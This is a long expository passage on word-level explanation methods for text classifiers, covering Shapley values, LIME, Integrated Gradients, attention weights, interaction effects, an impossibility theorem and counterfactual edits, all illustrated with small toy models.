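The gradient for "bad" is −0.4 + 0.7*n*. Along the straight line from the empty review to the full phrase, it rises steadily from −0.4 to +0.3 and averages −0.05. The gradient for "not" is +0.6 at the full phrase and averages +0.25 along the same line.

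| Method | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a word out | +0.60 | +0.30 | 0.90 |
| Gradient at the full phrase | +0.60 | +0.30 | 0.90 |
| LIME, weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 | +0.46 | +0.16 | 0.62 |
| LIME, equal weights | +0.25 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| Shapley values | +0.25 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | +0.25 | −0.05 | 0.20 |

The score for "bad" is positive in methods that stay close to the full phrase and negative in methods that give the empty review a large role.

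Integrated Gradients matches the Shapley values only because of the formula for the in-between strengths. In a real network, training determines how the network behaves at those strengths, and the two methods generally differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, where the baseline is 0 and 0 and the input is 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while Shapley values split it equally. They call the preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

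Their paper also argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its type with certain desirable properties. Other researchers found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) gave corrected lists of properties in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. Such proofs help show what a method assumes, but not that a commenter or moderator needs a score with those properties.

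### What counts as a missing word

All the scores for model A use 0.5 as its output for an empty review. But a developer could represent "no words" in other ways, such as two copies of the special token that stands for a hidden word, and a real classifier would probably give each a different output. Suppose the model's output for this alternative is 0.3 and, for simplicity, the single-word outputs don't change. The Shapley value of "bad" becomes half of (0.1 − 0.3) + 0.3, or +0.05. It is positive whenever the output for "no words" is below 0.4.

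For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every number in every vector is zero. They admit that this isn't a valid input, but argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that with a zero baseline, an input value near zero gets almost no score, whatever its effect, because the formula multiplies by the distance from the baseline.

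*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three ways to fill the gap left by a removed word. A method can use one fixed stand-in, average over words drawn from other inputs whether or not they fit, or average only over words that fit the remaining text. For the gap in "not ___", the second option might produce "not umbrella", while the third would favour words that often follow "not". The second and third give the same scores only if the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the third option but often use the second in practice because it's easier to compute.

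The choice of stand-in can greatly change even a single word's score. Suppose model A gives "not good" 0.2 and "not boring" 0.8. Then "bad" scores +0.5 if the stand-in is "good" and −0.1 if it is "boring". Both scores are correct, but they compare "bad" with different words.

The scores also depend on what counts as a unit. If "not bad" is one unit, its score is +0.2. Suppose instead that a tokenizer splits "bad" into two tokens, and that model A ignores either half on its own. With three players, "not" gets a Shapley value of +0.13 and the two halves of "bad" get +0.03 each. Together the halves score +0.07, whereas the whole word scored −0.05. The model and the text are the same, but the split makes it more likely that "not" is added before "bad" is complete.

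Some tools let users choose the units to be scored. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces one that lets them group words into segments before scoring. Participants in its user study found the resulting explanations more useful than those from two automatic methods, though that doesn't make the scores more accurate.

### Rewriting instead of deleting

Deleting words also produces text that no one would write. Classifiers learn from ordinary sentences, so their outputs for fragments like "movie bad" may be a poor guide to how they handle real reviews. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps LIME's linear fit but uses a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to fill the gaps with fluent text.

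For each set of words to remove, the language model writes one new version and leaves the other words unchanged. Half of the 20 versions are meant to keep the classifier's original label and half to change it. For the versions meant to change the label, the instructions forbid synonyms of the important words, since replacing "terrible" with "poor" would not change it. An earlier method called LLiMe let a language model paraphrase the whole text, which made it hard to tell which change had affected the output.

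The researchers tested the method on classifiers based on BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. They used 150 short texts in which people had marked the words that justified each label. The table shows how well each method ranked the marked words above the others, where 1 is perfect and random scores would get 0.5.

| Method | Film reviews | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
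|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP (scores groups of words) | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM came first on all three tasks, but on a second measure that gives more weight to precision, Integrated Gradients did better on film reviews and slightly better on hateful posts. LIME-LLM's lead on film reviews also depends on the language model, and its result falls to 0.578 when GPT-4.1 replaces Claude.

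Mihaila and colleagues describe these results as improvements in fidelity, but agreement with human markings measures plausibility. They also tested only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, which leaves out its errors, where an accurate explanation is most likely to differ from a person's reasons. In addition, the language model is given the target label, and the method favours hiding words that already seem important. Its scores may therefore partly reflect which words the language model associates with that label.

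LIME's results are also odd. Mihaila and colleagues blame the broken text that deletion produces, but noise alone should move a method's score towards 0.5, and LIME's score is far lower, at 0.255. Something more systematic must have put the marked words near the bottom.

The whole test took 58 minutes with Claude, or about 23 seconds per text, which is acceptable for an audit but slow for a busy comment section. LLiMe failed to produce valid explanations for 86% of the hateful or offensive posts, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

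Another way to avoid broken text is to average over many replacements. For models that generate text, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) averages over every token in the vocabulary, weighting each by how likely it is in that position.

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights give an incomplete picture of a word's influence, though they once looked like ready-made influence scores. A model with attention combines its tokens' vectors in a weighted average whose weights add up to 1. A developer can read off these weights without running the model again and colour the words to match. But the weights are never negative, so they can't show that a word counted against the output. Sundararajan and colleagues also objected in 2017 that attention is only one of several routes by which a word can affect the output.

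The dispute began in earnest with Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), which tested attention weights on a range of classification and question-answering tasks and found them only weakly related to gradients and to the effects of leaving words out. Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights in trained models, first by shuffling them and then by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals. The output often stayed nearly the same. They argued that if very different weights lead to the same answer, no single set of weights can faithfully explain it.

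In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the first result convincing but disputed the second. The parts of a model that compute its attention weights are trained together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text. That didn't show that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be *an* explanation without being the only one.

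In one of their own tests, they forced the model to pay equal attention to every word. Accuracy on a 0-to-1 scale hardly changed for news topics (0.964 to 0.960) but fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes. They dropped the two news datasets from later tests because attention can't explain much about a model that works just as well without it.

In another test, they gave attention weights to a simpler model that processed each word separately. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with weights from the original model. It scored only 0.503 with weights from a model they had trained to produce different weights from the original's. This suggests that the original weights contained information about which words matter. On a similar task about anaemia, however, the deliberately different weights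 did as well as the originals.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed attention weights and found that larger weights tended to affect the output more, but with many exceptions. Ranking the weights by their gradients predicted the effects better than ranking them by size. Most of these experiments used older networks with a single attention layer, so the exact results may not apply to current models, which have dozens.

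Later work has generally treated attention as a clue that needs checking. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) offers attention over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation, and tests it by removing the sentences with the most attention. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes attention as showing where a model routes information, but not how the model uses it. In its experiments, a language model was told not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, the word's share of attention was nearly the same whether the model used the word (0.011) or avoided it (0.012).

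Raw attention weights are therefore a poor choice for highlighting words to users. If a developer has to remove words to check the weights, the results of the removals would make a better explanation. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites a similar challenge from Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers worry about whether attention is faithful when other methods for scoring words already exist.

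### How often methods disagree, and how people choose

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanations at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one explanation method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. It bothered the data scientists when methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but they didn't expect the scores themselves to match.

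The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on a classifier that sorts news by topic. For each text they took the eleven words with the largest scores, about a quarter of the words in an average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of those words had the same rank in both lists.

This measure exaggerates the disagreement. If two methods rank the words identically except that one puts an extra word at the top, every other word moves down a place and the agreement falls to zero. Rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, is less sensitive to such shifts. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was between 0.4 and 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's was between 0.2 and 0.4. So the methods agree to some extent about which words matter, but a commenter could easily see different highlights depending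 on which method a site uses.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for predictions about criminal defendants. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was an option, and they chose the gradient multiplied by the input 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better.

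Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Half relied on personal rules, such as using whichever method was easiest to implement, and five had no way to decide. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more accurate. The paper's claim that 86% of practitioners use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do is based on these fourteen people.

Choosing an explanation by intuition is especially risky because it favours explanations that make the model look sensible. A developer could therefore reject the highlight on "gay" that exposes a toxicity classifier's fault.

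Some disagreement between methods comes from their biases. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two BERT-style models on meaningless sequences, such as random strings of full stops and commas, with random labels. No token or position carried any information, so the top scores should have been spread evenly. With one of the models, the plain gradient's top scores fell heavily on the first position. Integrated Gradients spread them more evenly across positions but gave more of them to full stops than to commas. The models may have caused some of this bias, but that doesn't easily explain why the methods showed different biases on the same model. The method that differed most from the rest was also the most biased, which is a modest reason to be wary of an outlier.

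Another response, proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to train models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This can't help with a classifier already in use, and methods that agree can still share a flaw.

Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes little sense to ask which of two explanations is correct without knowing what each assumes, and they want researchers to report those assumptions with the scores. For "bad" in "not bad", a developer would have to report that the score of −0.05 is a Shapley value, that the units are whole words, and that the baseline is an empty review, for which the model outputs 0.5. Changing any one of these can make the score positive.

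## What a score for each word leaves out

Even if a developer reports all these choices and computes the scores exactly, Model A's Shapley values of +0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad" leave out the main reason it labels "not bad" positive, which is that the words appear together.

### Interaction

Adding "bad" to an empty review lowers model A's output by 0.4, but adding it after "not" raises the output by 0.3. The gap between these two effects is the interaction, the part of the output that depends on the words jointly:

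interaction = *f*("not bad") − *f*("not") − *f*("bad") + *f*(no words) = 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.7

The interaction between "not" and "bad" is +0.7, much larger than either word's Shapley value. Alone, "not" changes the output by −0.1 and "bad" by −0.4. The Shapley method adds half of the interaction, 0.35, to each word's score, which gives +0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad". A reader who sees only those totals cannot work out how much of each came from the interaction.

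The loss matters to anyone who wants to act on the scores. Any of these three invented toxicity classifiers could have flagged a comment that contains two insults:

| Classifier | No insults | One insult | Both insults | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the insults up | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 | +0.45 | 0 |
| Needs only one | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.45 | −0.9 |
| Needs both | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.45 | +0.9 |

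Suppose a comment contains two insults and a classifier gives it a toxicity score of 0.9. The classifier might add 0.45 for each insult, give 0.9 if there is at least one, or give 0.9 only if there are both, and otherwise give 0. Each insult has a Shapley value of 0.45 in all three cases, so a site that displays Shapley values would highlight the insults identically. But if the commenter deletes one insult, the score falls to 0.45 in the first case, stays at 0.9 in the second, and falls to 0 in the third.

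*InstaSHAP* (2025) proves that SHAP is reliable across a whole class of models only if none of them has interactions between features. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) likewise notes that individual Shapley values can't show whether features reinforce or duplicate each other. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds that if a model's output is zero unless every feature is present, every feature gets the same score. If a classifier recognised a threat only from a complete twenty-word sentence, for example, all twenty words would get the same pale highlight.

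### Sarcasm, word order and missing information

Most readers will guess that the words in "not bad" belong together, because they are next to each other. In "Great, another update that deleted my files", however, the sarcasm depends on words at opposite ends of the sentence. In a classifier that classifies this sentence correctly, "great" might push the score towards praise when it appears alone and towards complaint when "deleted my files" follows. The Shapley value for "great" averages the two effects and could come out near zero, so the explanation would not highlight the most telling word.

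Scores based on deleting words also cannot attribute a difference in output to word order, because deleting words never changes the order of the rest. For example, "The film was long but good" is a recommendation, while "The film was good but long" is closer to a complaint. A classifier may well give these sentences different outputs, even though they contain the same words.

Highlights also can't mark a word that is missing from the text. Suppose an employer's classifier gives 0.2 to every covering letter that doesn't mention a driving licence, including an empty one. Deleting words from such a letter never changes the output, so every word scores zero. The applicant sees no highlights and doesn't learn that the missing licence affected the result.

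A model can also use facts it learned in training. If a fact-checking model labels "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true without being given any evidence, the highlights may show that the output depended on "Canberra". But the fact that makes the claim true is in the model's weights, and no word in the input corresponds to it.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reports a test of whether highlights can at least show where an answer came from. In one example, the supplied text pointed to the answer "Accra", while the model had learned "Havana" in training. A useful highlight would mark "Accra" if the model took its answer from the text. Across four datasets and five models, widely used methods such as Integrated Gradients were poor indicators of whether and how a model had used the text. A new method based on the model's attention did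 best in most cases, but all the methods were sensitive to the text's length and the answer's position in it.

### Model B: the same scores, a different model

People often read a score as a prediction of what the model would do with a slightly different text. A second toy classifier, model B, shows why this is risky.

| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| no words | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.75 |
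| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| "not bad" | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In model B, "not" adds 0.25 and "bad" subtracts 0.05, whether or not the other word is present. The interaction is zero, and the Shapley values are +0.25 and −0.05, the same as model A's.

If a reviewer deletes "bad" because its score is −0.05, model B's output becomes more positive, rising to 0.75, but model A's label turns negative. The reviewer can't tell from the scores which will happen.

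The missing piece is the interaction. In a two-word text,

effect of a word when the other is present = its Shapley value + half the interaction

For "bad", this gives −0.05 + 0.35 = +0.3 in model A and −0.05 + 0 = −0.05 in model B. Many other interactions would fit the same Shapley values, and deleting the word would have a different effect with each one.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a much more general version of this result. They treat reading a set of scores as a hypothesis test. Someone has two hypotheses about a model, for example that lengthening an essay would raise its mark or that it would lower it, and chooses between them by applying some rule to the scores alone.

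The rule's specificity is the probability that it keeps the first hypothesis when that hypothesis is true. Its sensitivity is the probability that it switches to the second when the second is true. Bilodeau and colleagues measure both in the worst case, on whichever model the rule handles least well. Their theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A person who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would get 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

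The theorem covers any method that is complete (its scores add up to the change from the baseline) and linear. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

Two more assumptions concern the inputs and the model. First, the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the small range in question. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line behaviour outside it, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size.

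Essay-scoring models that use only length can illustrate the proof. Suppose a student's essay has 500 words and the baseline essay has 100. Two possible models both give the student's essay 0.6 and the baseline 0.4, so by completeness, length gets an influence score of +0.2 in both. But the mark keeps rising beyond 500 words in the first model, while in the second it peaks at 450 and is falling by 500. A student who reads +0.2 as advice to write more would raise their mark under the first model but lower it under the second.

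The general proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the input, then adjusts each model's output further away until both get the same score. Any rule that uses only the scores must treat the two models alike, so it can only do better on one by doing worse on the other. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because the proof can build a separate function for each feature.

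A positive score doesn't mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials whose researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain rules about who could join a trial had no effect on the survival results.

### Experiments and a direct remedy

Scores may still work well on the models people actually train, even if a theorem shows that they fail in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of shellfish, and three were collections of images. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks and computed scores for twenty examples. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction to see how the model actually responded.

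The experiments tested whether the scores could be used to tell if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME, which are based on the model's behaviour near the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. No method did much better than chance on images.

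The toy models show why a method that makes only small changes to the input can do better. Leaving out only the word "bad" gives it a score of +0.3 in model A and −0.05 in model B, even though the two models have the same Shapley values.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model on the inputs in question instead of inferring its behaviour from scores. They prove that enough runs will show whether the model is sensitive to a small change, provided its output can't change faster than a known rate. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. In their example with ten features, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect more than 90% of the sensitive models without any false alarms.

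For many questions about text, the direct approach takes very little computation. A reviewer who wants to know what happens without "bad" can run the classifier once on "not". Open-ended questions, such as whether any rewording would get the comment through, take much more computation.

### How far the theorem reaches text

The theorem doesn't automatically carry over to scores for words. Bilodeau and colleagues prove it for continuous inputs and say the same proof would work for discrete inputs with more than a few distinct values. The length of an essay is such an input, but a word that is either present or absent has only two values. These are usually the value in the text and the baseline, which leaves no values in between at which to adjust the model, as the proof requires.

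In a one-word text, a complete score equals the output with the word minus the output without it, which is exactly the effect of deleting the word. With two or more words, the score may not equal that effect. Models A and B are an example of this, not a proof about all texts. The theorem does apply to Integrated Gradients if the features are the numbers in a token's vector, which vary continuously, but people edit comments by changing words, not these numbers.

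*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) study small logical functions of yes-or-no features. Both papers count a feature as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that is enough to fix the output. *A Refutation* describes functions of at most four features in which exact Shapley values give a relevant feature zero, or rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. These examples show that the scores can mislead even when each feature has only two values, but they don't show how often this would happen with a real text classifier.

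### Simpler models and narrower questions

The results are less damaging for simple models. In model B, the two Shapley values and the baseline output of 0.5 are enough to reconstruct the whole table. The same is true of any classifier that adds up a fixed contribution for each word. A site that used one could publish the scores, and commenters could work out the effect of any deletion.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, make this dependence on simplicity precise. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other inputs that the prediction alone would allow. For decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, SHAP is informative when the number of questions in a row is limited. When it isn't, SHAP is uninformative no matter how many inputs are explained. Even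 when features don't interact, SHAP can be uninformative if the effect of each feature is complicated enough.

Günther and colleagues prove these results for tables of data and leave text to future work. They also maintain that such explanations can be useful. A developer looking for bugs can investigate a high score and lose little if it turns out to be wrong. For example, LIME highlighted "Posting", and counting the word in the training data confirmed the problem. A rejected applicant can rarely make such a check, so a misleading score does them more harm.

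Günther and colleagues suggest giving people more information along with the explanation, such as how complex or stable the model is. For a text classifier, a developer could report how well the sum of the word scores reproduces the model's outputs on shortened versions of the text. The sum would fit model B perfectly and model A badly, so a reader would know to distrust model A's scores.

### From one text to the whole model

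Developers often form an impression of a whole model from a few highlighted texts. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) presents a way to test such impressions. One of its examples is a film review that praises a script as "memorable". In a sentiment classifier's SHAP scores, "memorable" gets 0.48 and "for" gets −0.02. A developer might conclude from these scores that strongly positive words get high scores and that the classifier ignores stop words (common words such as "the" and "of").

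An ExSum rule turns this impression into a claim that a developer can check, such as "words at least as positive as 'memorable' score 0.48 or more". Zhou and colleagues then measure three things:

- Coverage is the share of all words that the rule applies to, which is 1.6% here.
- Validity is how often the rule is right, which is only 3.1% of the time.
- Sharpness is high when few scores in the dataset would satisfy the rule by chance. Here it is 99.8%.

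The rule is right about 90% of the time only if it allows any score from −0.01 to 1, so we learn little more from it than that positive words rarely count against a review. The impression about stop words is more reliable, but still not reliable enough to trust, since only 64% of them score between −0.05 and 0.05.

The developer was right that strongly positive words tend to score higher, but misjudged the size of the effect. About 3.1% of strongly positive words score as high as 0.48, compared with only about 0.2% of all words, a roughly fifteenfold difference.

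Looking at more examples was of limited help. With ten texts, only one of the simple rules that Zhou and colleagues tried had a validity above 80%. With thirty texts, they could write a separate rule for each word, but this produced more than 500 rules, and similar words often had very different ranges.

They then spent about three hours writing nine rules by hand using 300 sentences, and tested them on another 1,910. Together the rules covered every word and were right 89.4% of the time. But they allowed such wide ranges that a randomly chosen score would have satisfied them about three quarters of the time. The scores of negation words were more predictable than those of strongly positive words, which is mildly surprising because negation depends so much on context.

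The rules also showed that stop words tended to get slightly positive scores. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the way SHAP hides words when scoring them. Sentences without their stop words are ungrammatical, and the classifier judges ungrammatical sentences more negatively. A developer could easily mistake these scores for evidence of how the classifier treats ordinary reviews.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that their rules may be so loose because scores for single words can't account for interactions between words. If so, summarizing the same scores more carefully won't make the rules tighter.

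### Scoring phrases and pairs of words

One remedy is to score a phrase as a unit, which gives "not bad" +0.2 in model A. The highlight then correctly shows that the phrase counted in favour of a positive label. But someone has to decide which words belong together, and the score doesn't show how the phrase interacts with the rest of the text.

Another remedy is to keep the scores for single words and add scores for groups. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) introduces *n*-Shapley values, where *n* is the size of the largest group that gets its own score. With *n* = 1 they are ordinary Shapley values. With *n* = 2 they separate the two toy models:

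| | "not" | "bad" | "not" and "bad" together | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.7 | 0.2 |
| Model B | +0.25 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.2 |

A reviewer who saw model A's row would know not to delete "bad", because that would also remove the +0.7.

Longer texts need scores for larger groups of words. *InstaSHAP* proves that scores for groups of up to *k* features can't fully capture any interaction among more than *k*, so pair scores miss part of any sarcasm that depends on three words at once. The number of scores also grows quickly with group size, from 190 pairs to 1,140 groups of three in a 20-word comment. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) finds that an exact measure of what Shapley values miss in a language model takes too much computation, and uses an approximation based on pairs.

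A commenter can't make sense of 190 pair scores, even if a developer can compute them. Colouring words works for single scores but has no natural equivalent for pairs, and isolated pairs often mean little. Pairs of spans (short stretches of text) are easier to follow. In one of Sun's examples, a model checks a claim about the Rodney King riots against a piece of evidence. The top single words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A pair of spans could link "the most populous county in the USA" to "Los Angeles County", which shows what the model may have matched. A program finds such spans by scoring pairs of words and then grouping words that are strongly connected.

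Sun's thesis reprints a 2025 comparison of single words, word pairs and span pairs. It covers two small language models, BERT and BART, on two tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text. With three scoring techniques for each type of explanation, that makes twelve comparisons:

- Removing the highlighted words changed the prediction most often with single words in seven comparisons and with word pairs in five. Span pairs never came first.
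- When the model saw only the highlighted words, span pairs preserved its prediction best in seven comparisons and single words in three.
- Span pairs were the most helpful in nine comparisons to a second model that had to predict the first model's outputs. They improved its accuracy score by up to 7.9 points out of 100.

Span pairs and word pairs also came closer than single words to what people had marked as important. Sun attributes the weaker result on removal to the extra words that make a span coherent but often contribute nothing to the prediction. A site that highlights spans would therefore mark some words that didn't affect the prediction.

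Word pairs were the hardest to read by the study's measure, while single words and span pairs were about equal. However, the measure was a calculation and involved no readers. It was the entropy of the scores,

entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is each explanation's share of the total score, ignoring signs. Entropy is low when a few scores dominate and high when many are similar. It doesn't count the time a person needs to read two spans and work out how they are connected, so it probably understates the cost of showing span pairs instead of single words.

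## Counterfactual explanations and what they hide

Readers have to infer from scores for words, phrases or pairs what the model would do with a different text. A counterfactual explanation reports the model's actual output for one edited version of the text.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these explanations as a way to account for automated decisions without describing the model. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and adds that it would have agreed at £45,000. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible:

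minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) = *y*′

Here *x* is the original input, *x*′ is the edited one, *f* is the model, *y*′ is the output the person wanted and *d* is a measure of distance. An edit is valid if *f*(*x*′) = *y*′. A valid edit is minimal if no smaller edit is valid.

To find such an edit, Wachter and colleagues turn the condition into a penalty and search for the *x*′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

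*λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term grows as the output gets further from the target, and *λ* sets how much weight that term gets. The program raises *λ* and searches again until the output is close enough. This works well for an income, which can change by a pound at a time. Changing "good" to "bad" can't be done in small steps, so methods for text mostly generate candidate edits and test them.

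Testing can easily show that an edit is valid, but it can rarely show that the edit is minimal because there are too many alternatives to try. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 20-word comment has about 600,000 single-word replacements and 171 billion two-word ones. An edit described as "minimal" is usually the smallest one the program found.

### What edits show about the toy models

Model A gives "not bad" a 0.7 probability of being positive. Deleting "bad" lowers this to 0.4 and deleting "not" lowers it to 0.1. Both are below the 0.5 threshold, so model A has two equally small counterfactuals. Model B, with the same threshold, gives 0.45 without "not" and 0.75 without "bad", so only deleting "not" changes its label.

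Edits can therefore distinguish two models that have identical Shapley values, but only if someone reports the right edit, because each edit shows only one way to cross the threshold. A company that reported only the deletion of "not" would give the same explanation for both models, and it would be valid and minimal for both.

Deletions also help to distinguish the three invented toxicity classifiers that give a comment with two insults a score of 0.9. Suppose that the site removes comments above 0.7:

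| Classifier | Smallest deletion that gets the comment through | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the insults up | either insult | 0.45 |
| Needs only one | both insults | 0 |
| Needs both | either insult | 0 |

The deletions distinguish the second classifier from the others, which the Shapley values couldn't do. The first and third still look alike unless the site also reports the new score, which requires no extra computation because the site has already run the model.

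### Adversarial examples, causes and advice

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model go wrong. The mathematics is nearly the same as for counterfactual explanations, and Wachter and colleagues call one type of adversarial change a counterfactual by a different name. The two differ mainly in what the edit looks like. Attacks on image classifiers often make tiny changes to many pixels, which people can barely see, and the resulting images are unlike any real photograph. A counterfactual explanation has to describe a change that a person can understand, and the altered input has to be something that could plausibly exist.

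*Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021) adds the requirement that the correct label change along with the model's output. That seems too strict for explaining mistakes. If changing "I am a gay man" to "I am a tall man" changes a toxicity model's output, the edit is informative because neither comment is toxic. The same paper notes that a counterfactual that makes no sense to the user strongly suggests the model's prediction is wrong, so such edits are worth keeping.

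A counterfactual is also a claim about the model, not about causes in the wider world. Wachter and colleagues imagine someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. "If you weren't a Capricorn, I would trust you less" accurately describes that belief, but it isn't evidence that Capricorns are more trustworthy. Similarly, an essay-scoring model might give a longer version of an essay a higher mark even if the extra length doesn't improve it.

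A counterfactual may also fail to give people advice they can use. A company could follow the Court of Justice's suggestion and tell people how a change in their data would have led to a different result, yet describe a change that nobody could make.

### No single distance between texts

The definition doesn't specify what *d* measures. A common choice for text is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Counted in words, "The film was good" is at a distance of 1 from "The film was bad", which means the opposite, and 4 from "I liked the movie", which means roughly the same.

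A program can instead convert each text into a vector that represents its meaning and compare the vectors. This handles paraphrases better, but two texts may score as similar because they share a topic, even if they disagree about it. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of measure in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* because no single one captures how similar two texts are. Neither kind captures what an edit means to the writer, who may see dropping an insult differently from denying that they are gay, even though each can be a one-word change.

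The choice of distance measure affects the counterfactual even when the inputs are plain numbers. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. One Black student had an earlier grade average of 3.3, an exam score of 28 and a predicted grade below the average. The researchers asked what changes would bring the prediction up to average. With an ordinary squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 5.3, an exam score of 28.9 and being white. When they scaled each feature by how much it usually varies, the grade average stayed at 3.3 and the exam score rose to 33.5, but the student still had to be white.

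### How programs find the edits

Early studies often paid people to write counterfactuals. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reports that one project needed four to five minutes and about $0.80 to write and check each one. The simplest automatic method removes words until the label changes. Martens and Provost used it to find which words made a classifier label a web page as adult content (described in both the survey and Wachter and colleagues).

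Other methods replace words. The program might look up an antonym in a dictionary, or run the classifier on many candidate replacements. Many of these methods use influence scores to decide which words to replace first. This saves time, but the search can miss a word whose score is misleadingly low.

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) trains a second model, the editor, to restore hidden words in a text, given the remaining text and the label. The hidden words are the ones that matter most to the classifier, as measured by its gradients. To explain a decision, MiCE hides important words again but gives the editor the opposite label. The editor generates 15 ways to fill the gaps, and the classifier scores each result. MiCE repeats this with different amounts of text hidden to find the smallest amount that still changes the label.

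| Task | Labels changed | Share of words edited | Fluency (1 = same as the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 17.3% | 0.981 |
| Newsgroup topics | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.968 |
| Reading comprehension questions | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.981 |

Fluency here compares how well a language model predicts the words of the edited text and of the original. It measures how natural the wording is, so it cannot show whether the edit makes sense as an explanation.

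An edit that changes a sixth of a long review doesn't explain the classifier's decision very precisely, though people's edits weren't much smaller. On 76 reviews that people had also rewritten, they changed 14.9% of the words on average and MiCE changed 17.9%. MiCE altered only about 30% of the words that the people had altered. This low overlap isn't necessarily a fault, because the people were trying to change the review's true meaning, while MiCE was trying to change the classifier's output.

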